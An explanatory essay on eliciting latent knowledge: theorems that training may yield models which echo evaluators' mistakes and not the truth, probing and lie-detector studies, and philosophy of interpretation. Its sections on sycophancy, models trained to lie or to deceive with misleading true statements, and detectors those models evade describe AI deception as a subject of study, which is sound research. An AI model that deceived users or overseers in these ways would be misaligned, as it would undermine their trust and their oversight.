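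For the last step, that the system does not believe those answers, Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by other researchers. It shows that an agent that performs close to optimally across enough different conditions must have a nearly accurate model of its environment. A system that can exploit all the developers' mistakes must therefore be able to recognise them as mistakes.

Random errors don't have this effect. If the developers had misgraded 10 drugs through unpredictable slips, the true answer would still be the one most likely to be marked correct for every drug. A direct reporter and an evaluation simulator would therefore give the same answers, and both would score about 90.

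This theorem applies only to a system that achieves an optimal score. A real system falls short of that, and might pick up only some of its evaluators' mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes experiments in which researchers trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model avoided some of the weaker model's errors but reproduced others. A plausible explanation is that the true pattern was simpler for the strong model to learn than the weak model's scattered errors. Systematic errors, such as always believing press releases, are also simple patterns, so training is more likely to pass them on.

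### When the evaluator is always right

Developers might respond by grading only questions whose answers they are certain of. Theorem 5.2 shows that training may still produce an evaluation simulator in this case. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, and that the training method does not favor any robustly capable agent over another.

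The proof compares two goals a system could acquire: giving the answer most likely to be true, and giving the answer the evaluator will give. When the evaluator is always right, the same answers achieve both goals. A system that always pursues the evaluator's answer will then get full marks in training, and nothing in an indifferent training method rules it out. When that system later examines code with a hidden flaw, it gives the engineer's mistaken verdict.

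The theorem shows only that training may produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely this is. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define in terms of the developers' knowledge. For all the developers know, the method could produce either a direct reporter or an evaluation simulator. Actual training methods favour some functions over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites several studies which found that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. This tendency could make an evaluation simulator very unlikely if the direct reporter is simpler, but it would make a simulator more likely if the predictor is so large that translating from it is harder than modelling a person. Developers would need evidence other than the system's answers in training to tell which case they are in, because those answers are the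 same in both.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. These assumptions exclude ontology mismatch, the main focus of Christiano and colleagues. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because the risk remains even if the system thinks entirely in human terms. But it also means that the definition of honesty doesn't apply to a system with no variable for the thing it is asked about. The framework also covers only questions about the values of variables. Whether compound C lowers blood pressure is a question about cause and effect, so someone would have to make "C works" a variable before the framework could cover it.

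The theorems are about agents, but Friedl and colleagues state that their results also cover non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. The Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of records rather than from an evaluator's verdicts, so it is unclear whether the theorems apply to it.

### LawZero's reply

Bengio and colleagues, who include Ward from the impossibility paper, respond directly to the ELK objection. The reporter in the vault example has to translate the predictor's private variables into English, but every variable in the Scientist AI is already named by a sentence, so they expect the Predictor to understand questions about unobserved causes. The Explainer also has to write out the latent statements it relies on. If it gives a plausible argument that doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, which the training objective penalises.

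Bengio and colleagues describe this as a partial solution and accept that ELK is "not fully resolved". The network might contain information that it never expresses in sentences. In principle, part of the network could even pursue a goal of its own, producing coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter most for safety. They argue that serious harm would require a long series of coordinated errors, which their training method gives the network no incentive to make. Their safety argument therefore does not require a complete solution to ELK.

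This reply partly changes the problem, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would add little overhead and work on whatever predictor developers had found most effective. LawZero proposes to build a different kind of predictor, which could avoid the translation problem if it performs well enough for people to use it. The appeal to consistency is less convincing on its own, since a sufficiently elaborate simulator would also be consistent. *Structural proxies* argues that consistency makes an AI system settle on one model of the world, but that model may not be the right one.

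### Testing the step from easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can test parts of the argument on current models by using questions they know the answers to and withholding those answers from the training method. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One method trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using only easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to harder questions, while other methods used no labels.

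The hard questions included school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. The accuracy of every method fell, in most cases by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the researchers asked which of a set of political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy.

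The step from easy to hard sometimes worked. The classifier trained only on number comparisons could also pick out malicious computer commands. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% with the 8-billion-parameter version. This is some evidence that larger models make the step easier, although it comes from one task and two models.

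None of these classifiers had learned to imitate an evaluator, because no evaluator had graded them on the hard questions. The character's opinion was a more noticeable pattern than the truth. But the results support a premise of the ELK objection, that a method can pass the usual tests and still track something other than truth. Canavan and colleagues could measure the failures because they had the right answers, which developers would lack if they used the same methods on questions beyond human ability.

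*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead assumes that a model will learn to satisfy its evaluator, and changes the evaluator. Each training example includes a description of how good the evaluator is, and after training the developers ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. One of the paper's two tests concerned sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was supposed to be.

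Models trained without the descriptions accepted 47.9% of the wrong answers. Models trained with them accepted 21.6% when the description specified an evaluator who could not be swayed at all. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the models learned to use the descriptions in six of them.

The test was also fairly easy. Whenever accepting a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, the true answer earned more, so the model had seen many evaluators who preferred accuracy and only had to extend the pattern to a stricter one. No developer could provide similar examples for compound C, because that would require an evaluator who knew whether it worked. A model asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator on that question might give the true answer or the answer that people would expect an ideal evaluator to prefer.

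## The case that ordinary language models already represent truth

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to training that depends only on a system's behaviour, but developers can also look inside the system. An ordinary language model might give a false answer about compound C even though its internal activity contains the right one. If so, developers could look for the answer there instead of relabelling the training data as LawZero proposes.

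### Why predicting many speakers might require the facts

Suppose a model has to predict what a university laboratory, a pharmacist and a patient will each write about C. One estimate of whether C works would help with all three predictions, as in LawZero's argument that a single fact can explain many reports. The model would then only have to learn how each source departs from the facts. On this view, though, nobody has to instruct the model to estimate whether a claim is true, because doing so already improves its predictions.

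Andreas describes an experiment in which language models kept track of facts. Researchers gave two models text adventures and descriptions of simple laboratory procedures, in which objects change as the text goes on. A simple classifier could read an object's current state from the models' internal activity with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied that state. When the researchers edited the activity so that it represented a full beaker as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out, so this information affected what the model wrote.

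Those texts were consistent about the beaker, but the sources on C contradict one another. Andreas does not expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to have its own beliefs about the claims they dispute, only those of whichever author it is simulating. For C, developers might find one answer when the model simulates the laboratory and another when it simulates the manufacturer.

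### Truthful personas

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues suggested how a model could learn a general notion of truth from many authors. No author is right about everything, but authors who are right about one subject are often right about others, and they may write in a similar style. The model could therefore group them into a "truthful persona". When the context suggests an author of this kind, the model would give true answers, even on subjects it has never seen that author write about.

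To test this, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on correct answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. Its truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers reduced them to 10%, and training on two ordinary question-answering datasets did not increase them. The questions have little to do with one another; learning that blood type does not affect personality doesn't help you judge whether one day's weather reflects the climate. The training therefore seems to have changed which kind of author the model imitated, more than the facts it had learned.

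The effect was weaker on a separate set of 83 misconceptions, where training on correct answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. A classifier could also predict from Alpaca's activity, before it answered, whether the answer would be truthful. Its accuracy reached only about 70%, compared with about 60% for always predicting a false answer.

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested where such a persona comes from by training small networks on equations by invented authors, some of whom misread the operators, for instance by subtracting where they should add. In one version, two authors were usually right about every operator. The network predicted that a new, mostly truthful author would be right about an operator it had never seen that author use. In the other version, each author was right about a different set of operators, and the network's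 predictions followed no clear pattern. It even predicted that the most truthful new author would get the unseen operator wrong.

The researchers could recover both the true answer and the false one from the activity of the network that had learned a truthful persona, whichever author it was imitating. The network appeared to compute both answers and then select one to output. If large models do the same, the true answer can be recovered from their activity even when they write a false one.

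This depends on reliable authors sharing a feature that unreliable ones lack. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what that feature is, and that it might be superficial. If it were mainly a formal style, a manufacturer that wrote its press releases like journal articles would end up in the truthful group.

### Reading out an answer with a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results:

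p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually train a probe on statements they have labelled true or false. They adjust only w and b, leaving the language model unchanged. If the probe works on new statements, a direction in the space of activations separates true statements from false ones.

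Nobody can label the claim that C works. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. The researchers complete each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations for both versions. They then subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. Finally, they train a probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

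Loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [min(p(Yes), p(No))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to both answers every time, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. If the question is whether C works, probabilities of 0.5 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No" give a loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

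Probabilities of 0 and 1 also give a loss of zero, so the loss cannot determine which answer is true. CCS sorts the answers into two groups, but identifying the true group requires other information. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed above 82% on the same model, so the activations still contained right answers that the model was no longer giving.

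### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test more systematically. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a particular mistake when it named Bob, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

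The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the right answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. The same method recovered 89% when it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the right answer, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give.

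The main advantage of CCS was supposed to be that it could learn from unlabelled questions, but it did less well. It recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, and only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's.

These experiments provide good evidence that a model can compute a right answer while giving a wrong one. But fine-tuning had rewarded every model for giving right answers when the prompt named Alice, so the training favored computing them.

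### What else a probe can find

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a perfect CCS loss is no evidence that a probe has found the truth. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when a question has the property, and does the reverse when it does not, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. The theorem does not show that training would find such a probe, because that depends on which properties are most prominent in the activations.

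Truth was often not the most prominent feature. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They note that these probes might only have been detecting whether the word Alice used matched the answer.

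A subtler version avoided that problem by leaving out Alice's opinion of the text in question. The prompt described her as always misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, although the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect such errors to persist because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

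Probes trained with labels did well in those experiments, but they can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained such probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B. The probes classified scientific statements with 81–83% accuracy, but negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", with only 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

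The problem posed by negation turned out to be fixable. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) reported a classifier that distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. Later researchers reproduced the approach by training on both affirmative and negated statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann also raise objections that more examples of negation would not answer. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and almost all of those are "commonly believed" or "asserted in textbooks". A probe that tracked one of those properties would score just as well in training. CCS also has a loss that rewards overconfidence. Assigning probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to a statement and its negation gives a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, whatever the model's evidence. A CCS probe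 therefore could not be relied on to output 0.79 as the probability that C works.

Even an accurate probe may not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster can predict the market accurately by reversing the uncle's advice, but those predictions are not the uncle's beliefs. To call something in the activations a belief, researchers would also need to show that the model uses it, as the beaker experiment did.

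### Asking another model to read the activations

Each probe is trained for one fixed question, but Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any plain-English question about another model's activations. The oracle receives a prompt containing a question and placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the other model's activations to the oracle's own at those tokens. They trained it on about a million examples, which consisted of questions about the instructions the other model had received, tasks that involved predicting nearby text, and yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?".

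The oracles could then recover information that was not in the text. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Another test used models that had learned facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, oracles for three open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, and an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%.

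These results are impressive for a method that needs no adjustment for each task, but they are much too low to rely on a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong and were not trained to express uncertainty. If an oracle answered that C works, the developers would not know whether that meant a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

The answer might come from the oracle rather than the model under study. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text alone. If asked about C, the oracle could recover the words "compound C" and give its own answer about the drug. The test with invented people partly rules this out, because the oracle had no information of its own about their favourite foods. The paper proposes better training conversations and activations from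 several layers at once, but says the largest gains will probably come from a better unsupervised training task.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an additional persona inside the model, rather than a separate decoder, to reveal information the model holds, on the theory that this persona has direct access to the model's internal states. If the main persona had recommended C while concealing a failed trial, the other persona should disclose the trial. But trainers could check that disclosure only if they already knew about the trial.

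### Truth probes in 2026

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes track the truth or the beliefs of the character a model is playing. They asked three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. The models also answered the same questions as ordinary assistants. This produced 8,916 responses, and the first author checked them by hand.

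When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. A probe could score this high by detecting that the prompt described a flat-earther. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same character's prompt, and several probes fell below 0.5.

Another test checked whether probes rank true answers above false ones when only the false ones follow the prompt's instructions. The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. Nearly every earlier probe ranked the false answers above the true ones. The table gives AUROC scores for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

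| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and their negations, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Pairs of truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
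| New probe: simple facts, plus questions with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its scores on the characters are better evidence because its training data included none of them. But other misleading patterns probably remain. On Google's Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

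A model that plays a flat-earther on request has no hidden purpose. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) also tested detectors on models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that earlier models of this kind often could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said, which makes both the successes and the failures of earlier detectors hard to interpret. Cooney's study used 13 models whose written reasoning revealed their beliefs.

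All four detectors did better on more capable models when tested on ordinary prompted lies across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the 13 trained models, the detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The judge did well partly because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. If a model's beliefs didn't appear in its reasoning, developers would have to rely on the weaker detectors.

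A lie detector can also miss deception that involves no lie. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. For example, a model promoting C could mention that three leading hospitals had tested it but omit that all three trials failed. Anthropic also notes on its Alignment Science Blog that such a detector scores only what a model asserts.

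The best results also depend on the definition of truth. Von Klinski and colleagues defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, and discarded every question that the assistant got wrong. Their new probe can therefore recover facts that the assistant would state if asked. If the assistant had learned about compound C from the manufacturer's press releases and C did not work, a probe that was perfect by this standard would classify "C works" as true.

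## The case that belief and meaning must be interpreted together

Researchers who train a probe to find out whether a model believes that compound C works must assume they know what "C works" means to the model. An argument from the philosophy of language casts doubt on that assumption. A speaker accepts a sentence as true partly because of what it means and partly because of what the speaker believes, so a record of the sentences someone accepts is not enough to determine either what the sentences mean or what the person believes. The argument was originally about people, but it also applies to a model that learns from people's statements and to researchers who try to interpret the model.

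### An untranslated language

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1960) imagined a linguist living among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word on other occasions, finds that people agree to it whenever a rabbit is in view, and writes down "rabbit". But people would agree on exactly the same occasions if the word applied to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of a rabbit. The linguist who chooses "rabbit" assumes that these people are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and no short word for rabbit stages.

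In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson gave the interpreter a better start by assuming that the interpreter already knows which sentences a speaker holds true, but not what they mean. The interpreter still needs the speaker's beliefs to work out the meanings and the meanings to work out the beliefs, a circle that Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*.

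In *Radical Interpretation*, a reply to Davidson's paper of the same title, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances. The interpreter has to use these facts to "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis wanted to know which principles connect the physical facts to the rest, and whether those principles leave more than one solution. He did not intend the exercise as a practical method.

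### Three readings of one reviewer

Suppose Vera reviews drugs for a newsletter. She writes that compounds B and C work and that D and E do not. In fact, B and D lower blood pressure, while B and C make patients feel better. At least three interpretations fit her reviews.

| Reading | What "works" means | What Vera believes | What Vera wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Lowers blood pressure | B and C lower blood pressure | To inform her readers |
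| Different meaning | Makes patients feel better | B and C make patients feel better | To inform her readers |
| Lie | Lowers blood pressure | B and D lower blood pressure | To sell B and C |

Each reading predicts all four of her statements with certainty, so the likelihood ratio between any two readings is 1, and by Bayes' rule their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. More reviews of the same kind would not help. For any meaning of "works", an interpreter can suppose that Vera believes it applies to exactly the drugs she praises. An interpreter can also suppose that she has a reason to write something other than what she believes. Even if she wrote "C lowers blood pressure" instead, she might mean a feeling of tension by "blood pressure".

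LawZero's rule for the Explainer does not remove this problem, because somebody or something must first decide which claim Vera made.

Her other behaviour provides more evidence. If Vera has high blood pressure and takes D, she probably doesn't believe her own reviews, at least if "works" means what it seems to. As Stokhof points out in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, even a constant liar can reveal that she is lying, because what people say is connected to what they do. But Vera might take D because it is cheaper, or because she wants her blood pressure to stay high. We can infer her beliefs from her actions only if we already have some idea of her desires.

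### What an interpreter has to assume

Davidson escapes the circle by holding belief steady while working out meaning. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides this "principle of charity" into coherence, which means treating the speaker's beliefs as largely consistent with one another, and correspondence, which means treating the speaker as responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would.

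A crude version of charity favours the second reading of Vera, because that reading makes all four of her statements true. The same principle would fail badly for advertising, because an interpreter could make every press release about compound C true by deciding that "works" means "sells well".

Lewis's version is more careful. The interpreter should give Karl the beliefs the interpreter would have formed with Karl's evidence and training, including any mistakes that evidence and training would naturally lead to. If the only trial Vera has read was a badly run one in which C seemed to lower blood pressure and D did not, it is charitable to conclude that she made a mistake. This version requires the interpreter to know what evidence a speaker has seen, and the interpreter may not be able to learn that from the speaker's words alone.

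Lewis also requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In decision theory terms, Karl should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks they are. Davidson, in an essay proposing a unified theory of meaning and action, likewise treats a choice as the result of how much a person values the possible outcomes and how likely the person thinks they are. So interpreting a choice poses the same problem as interpreting an utterance, because one observation depends on two unknowns.

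The mathematician Frank Ramsey had found a way to separate these two unknowns in the 1920s. His method starts with an event, such as a coin toss, where Vera does not care which side she bets on, so she must think the two sides are equally likely. Bets on that event then put her desires on a scale, because an outcome she values as much as an even chance of two others must lie halfway between them. Suppose a holiday scores 10 on this scale and winning nothing scores 0. Vera is offered a ticket that wins the holiday if C lowers blood pressure and wins nothing otherwise. If she values the ticket exactly as much as a guaranteed outcome that scores 3, she thinks the probability that C lowers blood pressure is 0.3.

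The method works only if Vera's choices are consistent. It also depends on her understanding the ticket as the interpreter does, which brings back the problem of meaning. Davidson wanted a theory that would solve for belief, desire and meaning together.

The environment provides another constraint. If Vera says "it's down again" when the cuff on a patient's arm shows a lower reading, and at no other time, she is probably talking about the reading. As in Quine's rabbit example, this evidence leaves finer distinctions open. There is also no direct evidence of this kind for "C lowers blood pressure", because no single event prompts people to say it. To interpret that sentence, the interpreter has to rely on what Lewis calls generativity, the requirement that sentence meanings follow from reasonably simple rules for combining words. If "blood pressure" contributes the same meaning to every sentence,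 an interpreter who learns that meaning at the bedside can apply it to a sentence about a drug.

Even with these constraints, strange interpretations remain. "Lowers blood pressure" might mean "lowers blood pressure if someone tests it before 2030, and raises it otherwise". Everything Vera has said so far fits that meaning equally well. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them genuinely resemble one another. He thought a correct interpretation favours the more natural properties, and proposed that the longer a property's definition in terms of the most basic properties, the less natural it is. This is similar to LawZero's preference for causal models with short descriptions, although Lewis thought naturalness was a feature of the world and not of a programming language.

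Lewis doubted that language alone would be enough. He thought Davidson's problem of working out beliefs and meanings from the sentences a speaker holds true might be "severely indeterminate" even if the full problem was not. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl had done and experienced, treating speech as just another kind of behaviour. Only then would he turn to the meanings of Karl's words. A model trained mostly on text is closer to the position of Davidson's interpreter. It may learn about prescriptions, sales and trial results, but mostly from what other people have written about them.

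### Swapping what the words refer to

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), challenges the idea that words refer to definite things. It shows that you could know whether each sentence in a language was true and still not know what the words refer to.

Take Vera's four compounds, of which B and D lower blood pressure. Let s be a rule that swaps C with D and leaves everything else as it is. Now reinterpret the whole language as follows:

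- A name that used to refer to x now refers to s(x).
- A predicate that used to apply to x now applies to s(x).

On the new interpretation, "C" refers to compound D, and "lowers blood pressure" applies to B and C. The sentence "C lowers blood pressure" was false before because the predicate did not apply to C. It is still false because "C" now refers to D, and the predicate no longer applies to D. Similarly, "D lowers blood pressure" is still true. The two changes cancel out in every sentence, however complicated. Someone can make the same kind of swap in every possible situation, so that each sentence is true in the same circumstances as before. Bennett, in *Davidson Review*, gives a version for Quine's example, in which "rabbit" might refer to rabbits or to whatever stands in some chosen relation to rabbits.

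This version doesn't affect whether "C lowers blood pressure" is true, but changing the meanings of only some of the words can. Suppose the manufacturer claims that C lowers blood pressure and D does not, and both claims are false. If an interpreter swaps what the two names refer to but keeps the meaning of the predicate, both claims become true. Putnam argued more generally that any consistent theory is true on some interpretation, provided the world contains enough things. An interpreter whose only rule was to make speakers right could therefore never find that a consistent liar had said something false.

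One reply is that the name "C" refers to compound C because the manufacturer's use of the name traces causally back to samples of that compound. Putnam responded that the word "cause" is also open to reinterpretation, so the reply only adds more theory to interpret. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis answered that the words must actually stand in the right relation to things, and that the truth of a sentence about causes is not the constraint. This seems right, although it doesn't specify which causal relation is the right one.

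Lewis's own solution was to appeal to natural properties. "Lowers blood pressure" is more natural than a predicate that needs a list of exceptions for swapped compounds. But naturalness does not determine what the names refer to, because C and D are ordinary chemicals and equally natural. An interpreter also needs the causal constraint to rule out the manufacturer's favourable interpretation.

Davidson accepted some of this freedom. On his view, different schemes of reference that give every sentence the same truth conditions are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, two ways of recording the same facts. Lewis also conceded that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of their parts, and that several interpretations may be equally good compromises when none satisfies every constraint perfectly. But he refused to accept that two interpretations that satisfied every constraint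 perfectly could differ on what Karl believes, what he wants or when his sentences are true. If someone proved that they could, Lewis would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

That is a reason to keep looking for constraints, but it doesn't show that enough of them exist. In *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation*, Ludwig argues that the radical interpreter's data are too limited to achieve Davidson's goal.

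### Behaviour without an assumption of rationality

The requirement that people have good reasons for their actions matters because people are often irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI system cannot learn what people want from their behaviour without assumptions about how rational they are, even if it favours the simplest explanation.

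They describe a person using two parts. The reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns that reward function into behaviour. It contains all the person's reasoning, along with any biases and false beliefs:

p(R) = the person's behaviour

The AI system observes only the right-hand side. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume it knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could not help. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

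Suppose Vera takes C whenever her blood pressure is high. Most people would say she wants to lower it and wrongly believes C will help. But her behaviour also fits a planner that takes C regardless of what she wants, combined with no desires at all. It fits a rational planner combined with a desire to do exactly what she does, or a planner that always chooses the worst option combined with a desire to do anything else.

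Preferring the simplest explanation probably would not lead us to a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The three odd explanations are close to the simplest possible, because a program needs little more than a description of the behaviour to produce them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is longer, because it has to specify when people are biased and by how much. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

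They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function adds very little to a program's length in any reasonable programming language. Simplicity therefore cannot reliably distinguish a person who wants low blood pressure and pursues it sensibly from one who wants high blood pressure and consistently does the opposite of what would raise it.

Yet people often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system would need some of them built in.

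### What a model of speakers would need in its prior

The same reversal applies to testimony. A model could explain a favourable review by supposing that Vera believes C works and writes what she believes, or that she believes C does not work and writes the opposite. The second explanation adds two reversals, which lengthen the program by a fixed amount, however many reviews there are. LawZero's preference for short programs might favour the honest explanation slightly, but relying on so small a difference would be risky. Measurements help more. If blood pressure readings show that C does nothing, the model can conclude that Vera's claim was false, assuming she was talking about blood pressure. The readings alone would not show whether she was lying or mistaken.

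A prior for a model of speakers would therefore need more specific versions of the philosophers' constraints. One is that people who share a language mostly mean the same things by its words. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, accepted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl is one member of a kind of being. For a statistical model, this means keeping the meaning of "works" largely fixed across thousands of reviewers while letting their beliefs and motives vary. If most of them stop saying that a drug works when blood pressure readings don't fall, that is good evidence about what Vera means too. The assumption is less useful when nearly everyone says something false about C, because the model may then be unable to distinguish a shared false belief from a shared meaning that makes the statement true.

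The model would also need to connect beliefs to evidence, as Lewis's version of charity does. Contextualized records could help, because the model might infer from a statement's source and date what the speaker could have read. It would then need a range of likely motives and some account of how they affect what people say, which statistical models of motivated speakers try to supply.

Finally, the prior has to favour ordinary properties over contrived ones. In LawZero's framework, whether it does depends on the programming language used to measure the length of a causal model. Armstrong and Mindermann note that nobody has settled what makes a programming language reasonable for this purpose. For any explanation, someone could design a language that describes it in a single character. Whoever chooses the language therefore builds a judgement about which properties are natural into a prior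 based on simplicity.

Researchers face similar choices when they interpret the model itself. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects the work of Quine, Davidson and Lewis to current research on how neural networks work internally. He proposes identifying an AI system's attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, as well as the concepts it uses. If researchers find activity that represents "patients believe C works", it matters whether the system is estimating that this is true or trying to make it true.

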